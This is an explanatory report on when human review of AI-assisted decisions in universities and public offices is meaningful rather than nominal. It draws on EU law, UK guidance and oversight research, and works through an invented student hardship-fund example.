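# Human-centred AI governance in education and public administration: when human review of AI-assisted decisions is real

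## What is an AI-assisted decision, and what should a person add to it?

An AI-assisted decision is a decision about a person in which an AI system supplies a score, a recommendation or a draft and a human formally decides. Examples include a lecturer confirming a mark that software proposed and a benefits officer refusing a claim that a program flagged. Schools, universities and public offices make decisions this way about grades, admissions, payments and investigations, and the people affected usually cannot go to another institution instead.

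Most rules address the risk of a wrong or unfair AI output by requiring a human to review it. Whether the review protects anyone depends on what the reviewer can do with the case, which is commonly thought to be determined by the reviewer's competence and authority. Competence is the knowledge, skill, information and time to tell a right output from a wrong one. Authority is the formal and practical power to reject the output without suffering for it.

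### Where the person stands

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, refers to "solely" automated decisions, which the consultation document *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) equates with decisions made without meaningful human intervention. A person's signature on the letter is therefore not enough to make a decision AI-assisted. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which polices data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes as flawed the assumption that a process is not automated if a human supervises it. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the EDPS says the organisation should presume that the process is automated and design its oversight accordingly.

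People in the field describe a person's role by its relation to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces a result. A human in the loop must act on each case before the decision takes effect. A human on the loop watches a system that acts by itself, and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the system's output takes effect without anyone looking at it first. "Over the loop" has no settled meaning. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), in its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, uses it as another name for "on the loop", and gives the example of a driver who lets a navigation system plan the route but can change it on the way. The DPEX Network's *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand* reserves the phrase for the governance of a system as a whole.

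The PDPC suggests choosing among these positions by the probability and severity of harm, and by whether human review is feasible. The ride-hailing company Grab makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute, too many for staff to check, and a poor allocation seldom hurts anyone, so Grab keeps people out of the loop. Refusing someone a benefit or failing their degree is much more serious, and these decisions come at a far slower rate, which is roughly why human review of each case became the standard answer in both sectors.

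Three parties affect the review. Under Article 3 of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, a provider is a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses the system under its authority. A university that builds and uses its own marking tool is both. The reviewer is the official, teacher or other staff member who checks the output in a given case, a role that none of Article 3's 68 definitions covers.

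### An invented example: the hardship fund

Imagine a public university with a hardship fund for students who cannot cover their rent or food. Students send in 10,000 applications a year, about 40 every working day. An AI system from an outside company reads each application and recommends granting or refusing it, and an officer signs the decision.

The company is the provider, the university is the deployer and the officer is the reviewer. The officer is in the loop because no payment or refusal goes out without their signature. An override is a decision by the officer that departs from the recommendation. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the officer corrects. An officer who signs but cannot in practice judge or change the result is a nominal human in the loop, and the officer described so far could be one.

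### What schools and public offices use AI for

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses of AI that EU legislators regard as high-risk. Providers and deployers of these systems have extra duties, including human oversight. Education is on the list because, according to Recital 56, AI systems used there "may determine the educational and professional course of a person's life". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives worked examples. The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, so the last column below may change.

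| Use | What the AI system supplies | What a person then decides | High-risk in the draft? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grading | A proposed mark for a test, quiz or exam | The mark | Yes, if it counts towards the final result |
| Admissions and placement | An evaluation of an application, or a recommended course level | Who gets in, and at what level | Yes |
| Exam monitoring | An alert about behaviour during a test, from cameras, keystrokes or the screen | Whether to open a misconduct case | Yes |
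| Early warning | Signs from a student's engagement and progress that the student may fail or drop out | Whether to step in | Generally no, for tools that only inform teachers |
| Misconduct detection in coursework | Matches between an essay and existing texts | Whether the student cheated | No |
| Benefit eligibility | A recommendation on entitlement, period and amount | Grant or refusal | Yes |
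| Fraud selection | A flag on a suspicious claim | Whether the claim is fraudulent | Yes |
| Case triage | A ranking by urgency, for instance for social housing or home care | Who gets help first | Yes |
| Drafting and advice | Answers to a case handler's legal questions about one application | Grant or refusal | Yes |

The coursework row looks odd, because a plagiarism finding can lose a student their degree whether they wrote the essay in an exam hall or at home. But Annex III covers the monitoring of students only "during tests", which the European Commission reads as a controlled testing situation that excludes homework and essays. The legal class is therefore an imperfect guide to where a wrong output does harm. If a university reserved careful review for its high-risk systems, some of its most serious accusations would be reviewed less carefully.

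In the fraud row, a person takes over only after the system has flagged a claim. The Commission still classes such tools as high-risk, because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or suspension before anyone has found anything wrong. Even if a reviewer later clears the claimant, a suspension can already have left them without money for weeks. Claims that the system fails to flag may never reach a reviewer.

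The draft includes a case similar to the hardship fund, software that assesses scholarship eligibility from a person's income, expenses and family size. The European Commission treats that software as high-risk because the money determines access to education. A hardship payment to a student who has already enrolled is slightly different, so its classification is arguable. But the university could not avoid the high-risk classification on the grounds that an officer is involved. The Commission says human involvement "has no effect on the classification", although it can help a provider show that a system does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting files.

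Good counts of AI-assisted decisions are scarce in both sectors, and the available numbers are mostly about tools and users. *Governing AI in education* (Gulson, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese company iFlytek has deployed AI tools, including adaptive assessments, in 50,000 schools. It also cites a January 2025 Pew Research Center survey in which 26 per cent of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork, double the share in 2023. Neither figure measures how often a machine's score contributes to a mark, though the second helps to explain why universities want detection software. AI in education receives little policy attention relative to its use. Of the 499 AI policy documents from around the world that Gulson and colleagues analysed, 36 dealt directly with AI in education.

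The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* describes governments adopting AI faster and faster, often piecemeal and without solid arrangements for governing it. Since April 2025, a White House policy has required US federal agencies to update an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year, but a list of uses does not by itself show how many people each one affects.

### What "human-centred" means

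"Human-centred" began as a designers' term for fitting a product to its users' needs and abilities. Policymakers adopted the term in 2019 and broadened its meaning. On 8 April that year, the European Commission issued a communication entitled "Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence", and an expert group published ethics guidelines the same day. *Ethics Guidelines for AI* (Gasparotti and Hoffmann, 2019) examines both documents. The experts wanted AI to be "in the service of humanity and the common good" and set out seven requirements, which CSER's *EU ethics guidelines published* lists, starting with human agency and oversight.

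The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles the following month, including one on "human-centred values and fairness". In November 2021, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, under which humans must keep ultimate responsibility, whatever they delegate to a system. Unlike these texts, the AI Act is binding law, and its Article 1 lists the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its purposes.

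The term "human-centred" may not add much. *Human-centricity in AI governance* makes three criticisms of how policymakers use it. They borrowed the idea from design without adapting it to public government, which reduces citizens to "users". They use the term mainly as a label for fundamental rights, which are necessary but set only a minimum. They also leave it so vague that officials cannot tell what it requires them to do differently.

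The complaint about users applies most strongly in a benefits office or a hardship fund, where an officer uses the software but the applicant, who never sees the screen, has something to lose. Software can suit the officer by saving time and hard thought, yet serve the applicant badly.

Guidance for officials has since become a little more concrete. In its AI Playbook of February 2025, which the OECD summarises, the British government asks for "meaningful human control at the right stage", but that phrase does not specify what the human should do.

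### What the person should add

The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. It calls oversight "effective" only if it has a tangible, positive effect on outcomes. An office could assign a reviewer to every decision and still not meet this standard. The standard does not specify which effects to look for, and people who defend human review have at least five in mind.

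Most obviously, a person should correct errors. The hardship fund's system might count a one-off loan instalment as monthly income and recommend refusal, and an officer who opens the bank statement would see the mistake.

A person should also add discretion in unusual cases, where the system may have applied its criteria correctly and still reached a bad result. The EDPS gives the example of an automated welfare system handling a case in which income records conflict with the declared income, or in which no document proves the applicant's hardship. The system should alert a person to such cases and, where necessary, hand them over. The EDPS adds that people should not rely on this, since many systems cannot reliably detect when a case is beyond their abilities. In education, the European Commission expects staff to use their professional judgement and knowledge of the student to accept or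 override a placement recommendation.

A human reviewer should also hear the affected person and give reasons for the decision, safeguards that administrative lawyers valued long before computers. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires the Union's institutions to hear a person before taking an adverse individual measure and to give reasons for their decisions. National laws contain similar duties. A student told only "refused, score 0.31" has nothing to answer until they learn, for example, that the fund counted a parent's salary. They can then reply that the parent stopped paying in March, but the reply helps only if someone can change the decision. Lawyers and policymakers use the term "contestability" to mean that the affected person can learn of the decision, understand the reasons and get it changed.

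Last, the public wants someone to hold responsible. A named officer can answer questions from a court, a manager or the student. Organisations can abuse this contribution most easily, and the EDPS warns against using human involvement to deflect accountability for what the system does. For example, an organisation could blame an officer who had only ten seconds to review a file, though that officer was poorly placed to take responsibility for the decision.

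These expectations are independent of each other. If the hardship fund's system became much more accurate, the officer would have fewer errors to correct and might do harm by overriding correct recommendations, but the student would have the same interest in a hearing. So even where software makes fewer mistakes than staff, that answers only part of the case for having a reviewer. Similarly, a kind officer who listens to every student and writes clear letters may still miss most of the wrong recommendations.

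### Three kinds of risk

Legal risk is the risk that a decision is unlawful, or that no court or appeal body can properly review it because the office cannot reconstruct how it was made. Organisational risk is the risk that working conditions prevent real review, for instance because caseloads leave no time to open the file. The EDPS also describes staff who do not override the system because they fear the consequences if it later turns out to have been right. Cognitive risk is the risk that the reviewer's own judgement shifts towards the system's output. Its best-known form is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it.

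A single wrong refusal from the hardship fund could involve all three. The officer, with thirty more files to sign before five o'clock, glances at the bank statement, sees what the recommendation has led them to expect, and sends a letter whose only stated reason is that the application did not meet the criteria. The remedies differ. Training against automation bias will do little for an officer who has no time to read, and more time for each file will not help much if the officer's manager treats every override as a mistake to explain.

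## What are the six elements of a human-centred governance framework?

A governance framework is an organisation's standing arrangement for deciding which AI systems it uses, who answers for them and what happens when they go wrong. For AI-assisted decisions about people, the arrangement has to cover six elements:

1. purpose and legal basis
2. risk classification and impact assessment
3. quality of the data and the system, including procurement
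4. review by people with competence and authority
5. transparency, records and reasons
6. challenge, redress and monitoring

No published framework appears to use exactly these six elements for both education and public administration. The list groups duties that recur in frameworks written for one sector or the other. Making procurement a seventh element, or combining records with monitoring, would not change the work staff have to do.

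Pesek (2026), in *Rethinking Education Governance in the Age of AI*, argues that AI in education is fundamentally a governance issue, because it changes how authority, responsibility and accountability are distributed. The hardship fund is a small example. Before the university bought the software, an officer read the application, decided and wrote the letter. Now a company has chosen which facts the system extracts, the university's buyers have accepted that choice, and the officer signs at the end. If a student goes hungry after a wrong refusal, each of them can point to someone else. A framework should therefore name a person for each element, and a record that this person must leave. For the fund, the assignments could look like this:

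| Element | Who carries it out | Record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose and legal basis | Head of student support, with a lawyer | A short statement of what the fund is for, which rule permits the decision and who may take it |
| Risk and impact | Head of student support and data protection officer, after talking to students | A dated assessment, including the risks that remain and who accepted them |
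| Data and system quality | Procurement staff, an analyst and the company | The contract, test results and a list of software versions |
| Review | The officer, and the manager who sets the caseload | For each case, the recommendation, the decision and the reason for any difference |
| Transparency, records and reasons | The officer for each letter, the head of student support for the public notice | The letter, the notice and the case file |
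| Challenge, redress and monitoring | An appeal officer who did not take the decision, and the head of student support | Appeal results, error counts and changes to the system |

The head of student support also answers for the arrangement as a whole. The UK Government's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* calls such a person the senior responsible owner and tells public bodies to nominate one for each AI project. Under the same guidance, the public organisation is always responsible for any decision that an AI system supports, even if it bought the system from a company. The Scottish Government's *Principles for using AI* contain a similar rule for the teams that run public services.

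### Purpose and legal basis

This work starts before anyone chooses software, when an official writes down the problem and considers whether AI is a sensible way to solve it. The OECD's *Enablers, guardrails and engagement for unlocking trustworthy AI* cites research by RAND, an American research organisation, which found that poor understanding of the problem and needless use of AI are two main reasons AI projects fail.

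A lawyer then checks that the rules allow the arrangement. The UK Government warns that legislation may require a particular person to take a decision, or may prohibit an organisation from delegating it to a machine. The fund's regulations could well require the head of student support to decide.

The statement of purpose also determines what counts as a wrong recommendation. Suppose the system recommends refusing a student who cannot pay the rent, because the student seems likely to drop out. If the fund exists to relieve need, the recommendation is a mistake and the officer should override it, but it may be defensible if the fund exists to help students finish their degrees. Until the university chooses between these purposes, nobody can calculate a catch rate, because nobody knows which recommendations were wrong.

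The statement should also limit what the software may do. For education, *Who Decides in AI-Mediated Learning?* (2026) recommends specifying which decisions are fully automated and which a person reviews. *AllotNet* (2026), which describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid, has a rule that would suit the fund. The system may queue cases for people to review, but it may not reject anyone by itself. The queue can still affect the outcome, because a student at the bottom may lose their room before an officer opens the file.

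### Risk classification and impact assessment

Classification determines how strict the applicable rules are. An organisation also needs an impact assessment, a written study of who could be harmed, how, and what the organisation will do to prevent it.

Many organisations already write impact assessments for their use of personal data. In the UK Government's version, staff describe the purpose, map where the data goes, and mark the stages where the system may affect people and where a human takes part. They ask the people concerned for their views and record the risk that remains after safeguards. If that risk is high, the organisation must consult the data protection regulator before it starts processing the data.

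At the fund, the assessment would probably find that wrong refusals do more harm than wrong grants, because a student who is wrongly refused can lose their home, while a wrong grant only costs the university some money. The officer has six hours for 40 files, or nine minutes for each. If 12 of the 40 recommendations are refusals and the university accepts a three-minute check on each of the 28 grants, the officer has 23 minutes for each refusal. The shorter checks will let more undeserved grants through, and someone senior should agree to that in writing.

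The people who write an assessment may also overlook those with the most to lose. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), which proposes ways of studying AI policy while governments are still making it, suggests comparing the groups a document names with the people who helped discuss and draft it. If a university's own assessment mentions students estranged from their parents, the university could check whether any of them helped to write it. Those students would have pointed out that they cannot supply the parental payslip the fund requires.

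### Quality of the data and the system

Suppose the fund's system counts a loan instalment as monthly income in 5 per cent of applications. That makes 500 wrong recommendations a year, or two every working day. Fixing the software prevents all of them. Without the fix, an officer has to spot the two wrong ones among forty recommendations every day, and will probably miss some.

An analyst can find such an error before launch by running the system on a few hundred old applications that experienced staff have already decided. The sample should include many unusual cases. The UK Government recommends testing systems on extreme or rare events and comparing results across groups of people, so the university should look separately at groups such as students with children and students with irregular pay. An average over all 10,000 applications could hide poor results for both groups.

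Procurement belongs here because a university can sign a contract that prevents it from checking the system. If the company keeps the system's workings secret, the officer may see only a score. The UK Government advises project teams to involve commercial staff from the start, and notes that contracts can require transparency from suppliers. The fund's contract would need to give the university the facts the system used in each case, access to the logs and notice of every new version. The university needs that notice because an update can bring back an old error even if nobody at the university has changed the software.

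Staff also need to know not to treat AI outputs about individuals as facts. The UK Government describes these outputs as statistically informed guesses, but "monthly income: €900" looks like a fact on a screen. If the figure linked to the relevant line in the bank statement, the officer could check it in seconds. A university can get a company to provide such links much more easily before it signs the contract than afterwards.

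### Review by people with competence and authority

The officer compares the recommendation with the application and its documents, then grants, refuses or asks for more information. This takes both technical and organisational preparation, which the checklist in *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) lists separately. The ability of humans to pause, override or reverse an automated decision is a technical measure, while defining who is responsible for oversight and building the task into the workflow are organisational measures. A university that buys software with an override button has done only the technical part, and officers will seldom use the button if their timetable includes no time for reading.

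An override changes one case, but the system can still make the same mistake with the next student. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) addresses this by giving different powers to different people. In its example, a system assesses applicants from transcripts, and the transcription produces more errors for some applicants than for others. A reviewer of individual cases can ignore the AI's evaluation and assess the applicant independently. Staff who monitor the whole system and compliance staff can both stop the evaluation module, and compliance staff also suggest ways to fix unfair results. Each group reports to the others. At the fund, the officer could override a recommendation, and the head of student support could switch recommendations off until the company had fixed them.

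Teaching software offers a model for the record of each case. *Instructional Governance by Design* (Dickey, 2026) lists edit rates (how often staff change a draft) and approval latency (how long they take to approve it) among the evidence that people control a tool. One of its cases is BoilerTAI, which drafts replies for a course's discussion forum. Staff edit a draft or prompt the system again before they approve anything for publication. The fund could keep the same data at almost no cost, but it would need to interpret the data carefully, since an officer who takes twenty minutes over a file may have spent some of that time on other work.

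### Transparency, records and reasons

The public should know that the system exists, the student should learn why the fund refused, and an auditor should be able to reconstruct the case a year later. No single document can meet all three needs. British central government departments, for example, must publish information about the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making, following the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Students would learn from such a notice that software reads their applications, but would find nothing in it about their own cases.

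According to *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (2026), which discusses exams and university admissions, the European disclosure rules are meant to help people understand decisions that affect them and eventually challenge them. A technically correct explanation of the software, such as "income contributed 0.4 to your score", does not help them do either. A useful letter would say that the officer refused the application because the bank statement appears to show a monthly income of €900, which is above the fund's limit.

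An organisation can keep excellent records that are useless to the person affected by a decision. *Between Niti and Nyaya* offers two tests that apply here: whether the state, the public or both can use what an instrument records, and whether a provision is a duty of the agency or a right of the affected person. If the university stores every recommendation in a log that only its auditors may open, it has fulfilled a duty, but the student has nothing to show an appeal officer.

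### Challenge, redress and monitoring

Challenge means that the student can ask someone who did not make the first decision to review it. Redress means that the student gets the money early enough for it to help. Monitoring means that the university looks for patterns across cases, including those in which nobody complained.

The UK Government tells public bodies to make people aware of the AI system, provide clear and accessible ways to appeal, and have a process for investigating what users report and changing or withdrawing the system if necessary. It adds that someone needs time to answer incoming messages, and that the organisation needs a plan for keeping essential services running if it has to stop the system. For the fund, this plan requires enough trained staff to read 40 applications a day without the system's recommendations.

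If one student appeals over the loan instalment and wins, the university would do far more good by searching its records for other applicants with the same error and reopening their cases than by just paying that student and closing the file. There may be hundreds of these applicants, and they will not appeal if they believe the letter. The UK Government acknowledges that appeal routes are insufficient by themselves, because people may not realise they have been harmed.

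### What fails when one element is missing

Take the student with the loan instalment through the fund again, each time with a single element removed.

Without a written purpose, one officer overrides the refusal because the student has no food, and another confirms it because the student's marks are poor. Both can defend their decisions, and an appeal officer has no standard for judging who was wrong.

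Without an impact assessment, the university never notices that recommendations to refuse are the dangerous ones. The officer therefore spends nine minutes on every file, including the student's, which contains an eleven-page bank statement.

If the university skips the checks on data and software, the officer may still correct this student's case. But the same error recurs twice a day for as long as the fund uses the system, and when the officer is ill, a stand-in who doesn't know about the problem signs the letters.

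Without review, the student receives the mistaken refusal. They may get it changed on appeal, but weeks after an officer could have changed it in a morning. The decision may also count as solely automated, which has its own legal consequences.

If the university keeps no record of its reasons, the student can appeal only by asking it to reconsider. The appeal officer sees only a score of 0.31 and a signature, and knows no more than the student about what went wrong. Staff who monitor the decisions also cannot count how often each type of error occurs if nobody recorded it.

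Finally, if there is no way to challenge the decision, the student receives a clear letter containing a false statement about their income and has nobody to send the correction to.

Some of these gaps are easier for management to see than others. Bad data and absent review produce more wrong decisions, which someone may eventually notice. Removing reasons or appeals may not change the number of wrong refusals, but it reduces the number of successful complaints. A university that cut both to save money could therefore see its complaint figures improve.

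### How published frameworks compare

The UK Government's playbook for public bodies comes closest to covering all six elements. The OECD writes for whole governments and groups its advice into "enablers" such as data, skills and procurement, "guardrails" such as transparency and risk management, and "engagement" with the public and civil servants. The OECD's *Unlocking the potential of trustworthy AI in social security* applies the same three headings to benefits agencies.

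Other frameworks also have six parts, but the parts differ. *Human-Centred Governance for Responsible AI Adoption* (Wong, 2026) sets out six phases for organisations in general, from strategic alignment to legal assurance. Dickey uses six dimensions to describe an AI teaching tool. Charles Sturt University in Australia publishes SECURE, a checklist of six yes-or-no questions for someone about to use an AI tool. According to *Use This Simple AI Framework to Stop Drowning in AI Governance* (Vota, 2026), a person who answers "no" to all six may go ahead, while a "yes" means pausing, trying to reduce the risk and, if necessary, going to the IT department.

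| Element | UK Government | OECD | Wong | Dickey | SECURE, as Vota describes it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose and legal basis | Yes | Yes | Yes | Purpose only | No |
| Risk and impact | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: the AI's role should suit the stakes | Partly: a quick screening |
| Data and system quality | Yes | Yes, including procurement | Data and testing, but not procurement | Partly: fit with the course | No: it covers privacy and copyright instead |
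| Review | Yes | Covers skills and oversight | Training and oversight, but no stated power to override | Yes: staff approve, edit or override | One question, on whether a person reviews critical outputs |
| Transparency, records and reasons | Yes | Covers transparency | Documentation, but no reasons for the affected person | Logs and dashboards for staff | No |
| Challenge, redress and monitoring | Yes | Covers auditing and accountability | Monitoring, but no appeal | Monitoring and revision, but no appeal | No |

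The OECD entries are broad because the OECD framework describes what a government should provide. A heading on accountability, for example, gives little detail on how an individual student can appeal.

Some of the gaps are reasonable. Dickey's portfolio includes a tool that draws diagrams for programming courses, which doesn't need an appeals procedure. The gaps would become a problem if a department used the same profile for software that proposes marks. SECURE has a similar limit. An officer at the hardship fund would answer "yes" to the question about personal information and would rightly have to pause. But the question about human review would raise no concern, because a human signs every letter and the checklist has no question about whether that human can judge the case.

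Appeals are the element most often missing from frameworks outside government, and governments may not do much better in practice. BCG's *Trust Imperative 5.0* (2026) found that all the governments it studied in detail already had some combination of AI principles, named accountable roles, committees, risk-based assessments, transparency requirements and procurement controls. That list doesn't include human review or redress, though those governments may well provide both under older administrative law. Still, a central office can set up most of the listed items by itself, whereas review and redress take staff time for every case.

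For schools, the Council of Europe's *Conference “Ensuring quality education in the AI era”* (2025) announced a Compass for AI and Education, planned for March 2026. Its topics are AI literacy, regulation and governance, teaching and assessment with AI, and the evaluation of educational technology, which are too broad to compare with the six elements one by one. Firmer duties may follow, since the work programme in the Council of Europe's *First Meeting of the Committee of Experts on AI and Education* includes a proposal for a legal instrument, under a mandate that runs through 2027.

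### The objection that frameworks become paperwork

Vota, who writes about humanitarian organisations, calls much of their work on AI "governance theater". By Vota's figures, 80 per cent of aid workers use AI tools daily, while fewer than a quarter of their organisations have a formal AI policy. Committees spend weeks on simple uses, riskier ones get little scrutiny, and staff keep using commercial chatbots in the meantime. A university could have the same problem if it keeps a forty-page impact assessment on file while an officer signs forty letters in a morning, with little time to review each one.

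The frameworks offer little evidence to answer this. Wong built the six phases from existing literature and standards, collected no new data, and says that future research should validate them empirically. Dickey derived the six dimensions from seven teaching tools and then applied them to four published systems. This shows that the vocabulary fits a range of tools, but not whether students or staff are better off. Vota's claim that SECURE speeds up deployment rests on an estimate that "probably 80%" of current humanitarian uses could go ahead without approval. A university would most want a comparison of the number of wrong refusals in similar offices with and without a full framework, but nobody seems to have made one.

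Elzerman (2026) probably gives the best reply in *AI governance is a duty of care, not a branding exercise*, which argues that university governance should be practical, proportionate and iterative. On this view, the mistake is to treat every use the same way. A lecturer who wants help wording a reading list needs six quick questions at most, while the hardship fund needs all six elements because a mistake could lead to someone losing their home. The university should revise those elements as appeals and errors come in.

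Impact assessments should be proportionate, but a proportionate one can be as useless as a long one. A better test is whether anybody works differently because of it. An assessment passes if it shifts the officer's time from reviewing grants to reviewing refusals, but not if it only records "risk: medium; mitigation: human oversight".

A more fundamental objection would hold even if every form were honest and complete. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that human review suits narrow tools, where a person only has to judge whether an output makes sense in a wider context. General-purpose AI takes over the person's analysis. To find an error, the reviewer must already know the correct analysis or work it out independently, so an office gets the promised savings only to the extent that it relaxes the checking. The paper calls the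 usual human-in-the-loop principle incoherent for such tasks.

Checking work is sometimes much quicker than doing it. If a language model drafts an assessment of a student's finances and cites a line of the bank statement for each figure, an officer can verify the figures in a few minutes. But the citations don't show what the draft left out. To discover that the draft omits a letter about an eviction, the officer has to read the whole application, which is the work the university bought the software to avoid.

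## When is the human in the loop only nominal?

A human in the loop is nominal if they cannot judge the decisions they sign or cannot change them. A hardship fund officer who has no time to open an applicant's bank statement cannot judge the AI's recommendation, and an officer whose manager reverses every override cannot change it. Both sign the same letters as a careful colleague, so an auditor who sees only the signatures cannot tell which applications somebody checked.

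Researchers have several names for nominal human oversight. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, list "fictional human oversight" among the hidden risks of AI, and call oversight "nominal" where reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework developed from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, warns of "symbolic" oversight that creates an illusion of control. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, write of people who "merely rubber-stamp" decisions. "Rubber-stamp" describes what the reviewer does and can suggest laziness, whereas "symbolic" and "fictional" describe what the organisation has set up.

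Blaming the reviewer is often unfair. Guillaud (2026), in *De la pantomime du contrôle humain*, calls nominal human control a pantomime and recounts what the researcher Antonio Aloisi experienced at an airport. An airline's algorithm had sold more tickets than the plane had seats. Two seats were left, and the staff gave them to the first two people on the waiting list without considering anyone's circumstances. The staff may well have seen who most needed to fly, but their job was to follow the procedure.

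The difference also matters legally. *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* (Huq, 2026) explains that the UK's specific safeguards for solely automated decisions, such as a right to contest them, do not cover decisions with meaningful human involvement. A student could therefore lose those safeguards if the university passed off a nominal review as a real one.

### What the reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and work out what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

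1. Causal power: the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. For software that assesses university applications, it might be enough that the reviewer can disregard the output and report problems to the provider. "Pseudo-options" do not count, for example a stop button that doesn't work, or an objection that everyone ignores by default.
2. Epistemic access: the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it. They do not need perfect knowledge.
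3. Self-control: the person can decide on an action and follow through with it. Severe tiredness can prevent this, and so can a job so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
4. Fitting intentions: the person wants to do the job properly. A racist reviewer who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly may meet the first three conditions, but not this one.

Each condition is necessary, and together they are sufficient. Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three amount to moral responsibility, but they caution against applying their definition in law. On this view, an officer who could not access the bank statement is not morally responsible for missing the loan instalment on it, even though the officer's name is on the letter.

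The conditions come in degrees, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much of each is enough. So a person's review can be real for one type of case and nominal for another. The officer may read a British bank statement in a minute but not know how to interpret a tax return from another country. If the fund receives many applications from international students, the same officer's review could be real for most applicants and nominal for the rest.

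*Keeping an Eye on AI* breaks these conditions into smaller ones that an organisation can check. For monitoring, the relevant information has to be available, and the reviewer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. The officer's review of the loan instalment could fail at any of these steps. The screen might show only a monthly total. The full statement might be available, but the officer might miss the instalment on page seven of eleven. Or the officer might find the line "€900" and take it for wages. A link to the right page would solve the second problem but not the third.

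The framework has two preconditions for intervention. The reviewer must be able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness, a correct understanding of the situation and coordination with colleagues. Intervening must also be feasible, given the effort, the cost, the organisation's policies and how often the need arises. An override that requires a twenty-minute form is hardly feasible for an officer who has nine minutes per file, even if the rules allow it.

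The researchers found a problem with coordination, another item on that list, when they tried out their template on a hiring process. The process had two formally designated overseers, and responsibility risked becoming diffuse between them. A university that adds a second signature to each refusal may have the same problem, with each officer trusting the other to have read the file.

### What the arrangement around the reviewer needs

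Some accounts of human control start from the whole arrangement of people and software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, developed theirs for the debate on autonomous weapons, in which many governments and campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" without a detailed theory of it. Someone who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on is in the loop, but has too little information and too few options to be in control. People can also have real influence over one part of a process but not over the part that matters more morally. The fund's officer might be free to decide every case but have no say over a rule that counts a parent's salary as available to the student.

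They propose two necessary conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system should respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains tracking in terms of how far the system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons and goals. If the university decides that need should count for more than good marks, the recommendations should change to reflect that. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me*, an interview study with physicians, points out that somebody must first settle whose reasons count. At the fund, that is the choice between relieving need and helping students to graduate.

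The second condition, tracing, requires that every outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who has a proper moral understanding of what the system does. That person need not be the reviewer. The university could meet the condition through a head of student support who understands the system and takes responsibility for it, even if every officer below signs without looking. Tracking and tracing are therefore better tests of whether people control the system than of whether a particular officer's review is real.

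*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) also considers the person affected by the decision. Crick, who is chief scientific adviser at a British ministry but writes in a personal capacity, proposes three tests: controllability, authority and contestability. If an arrangement fails any of them, a human in the loop can hide the fact that the organisation has in effect delegated the decision to the system.

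Crick starts from a September 2026 report by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights. The Committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to form a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The affected person needs to know that AI played a part in the decision before they can challenge its role.

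Contestability can improve the review by supplying information the reviewer lacks. The student knows that the €900 was a loan. If the fund sent its figures to the student before deciding, the student could correct the mistake in one sentence, and the officer would not have to find it on page seven.

Human review that is real today may become nominal later. In an abstract posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026), Arthur Sidney says the responsible person or body must keep the capacity to intervene as systems, vendors and dependencies change. Sidney calls a gradual transfer of practical power "authority drift". At the fund, it might begin with an update that fills in the reasons for refusal automatically, and continue when new officers never learn to write their own.

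### How much of this is competence and authority?

Most of it, though each account has something left over.

| Account | Competence | Authority | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sterz and colleagues | Epistemic access | Causal power | Self-control, fitting intentions |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | The understanding that tracing requires of at least one person | Very little, since the traceable person may not be the reviewer | Tracking, which depends mainly on the system's design |
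| *Keeping an Eye on AI* | Information, noticing and interpreting it, skill | Permission to intervene, and policies that make it feasible | Willingness, coordination |
| Crick | Information, time, knowledge of how the system fails | Permission and practical power to act | Contestability, independence from the output |

The fit depends on counting information and time as part of competence. If the university defined competence as attending a training course, the bank statement and the nine minutes would move to the last column. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their definition because it overlaps with their other conditions. They think competence makes a reviewer more likely to meet those conditions, and that a reviewer without it will hardly meet them at all.

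The clearest remaining problem is motivation. An officer can know that the €900 is a loan, have the authority to grant the money, and still refuse because they disapprove of students who borrow. More training would not change this, and more authority would make it worse, since the racist admissions reviewer can do more damage with the power to override decisions. Conflicting duties can have a similar effect on decent people. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must both prevent unfair selection and invite only the best candidates. If the fund's officer also had to keep spending within budget, every wrong refusal would make that easier.

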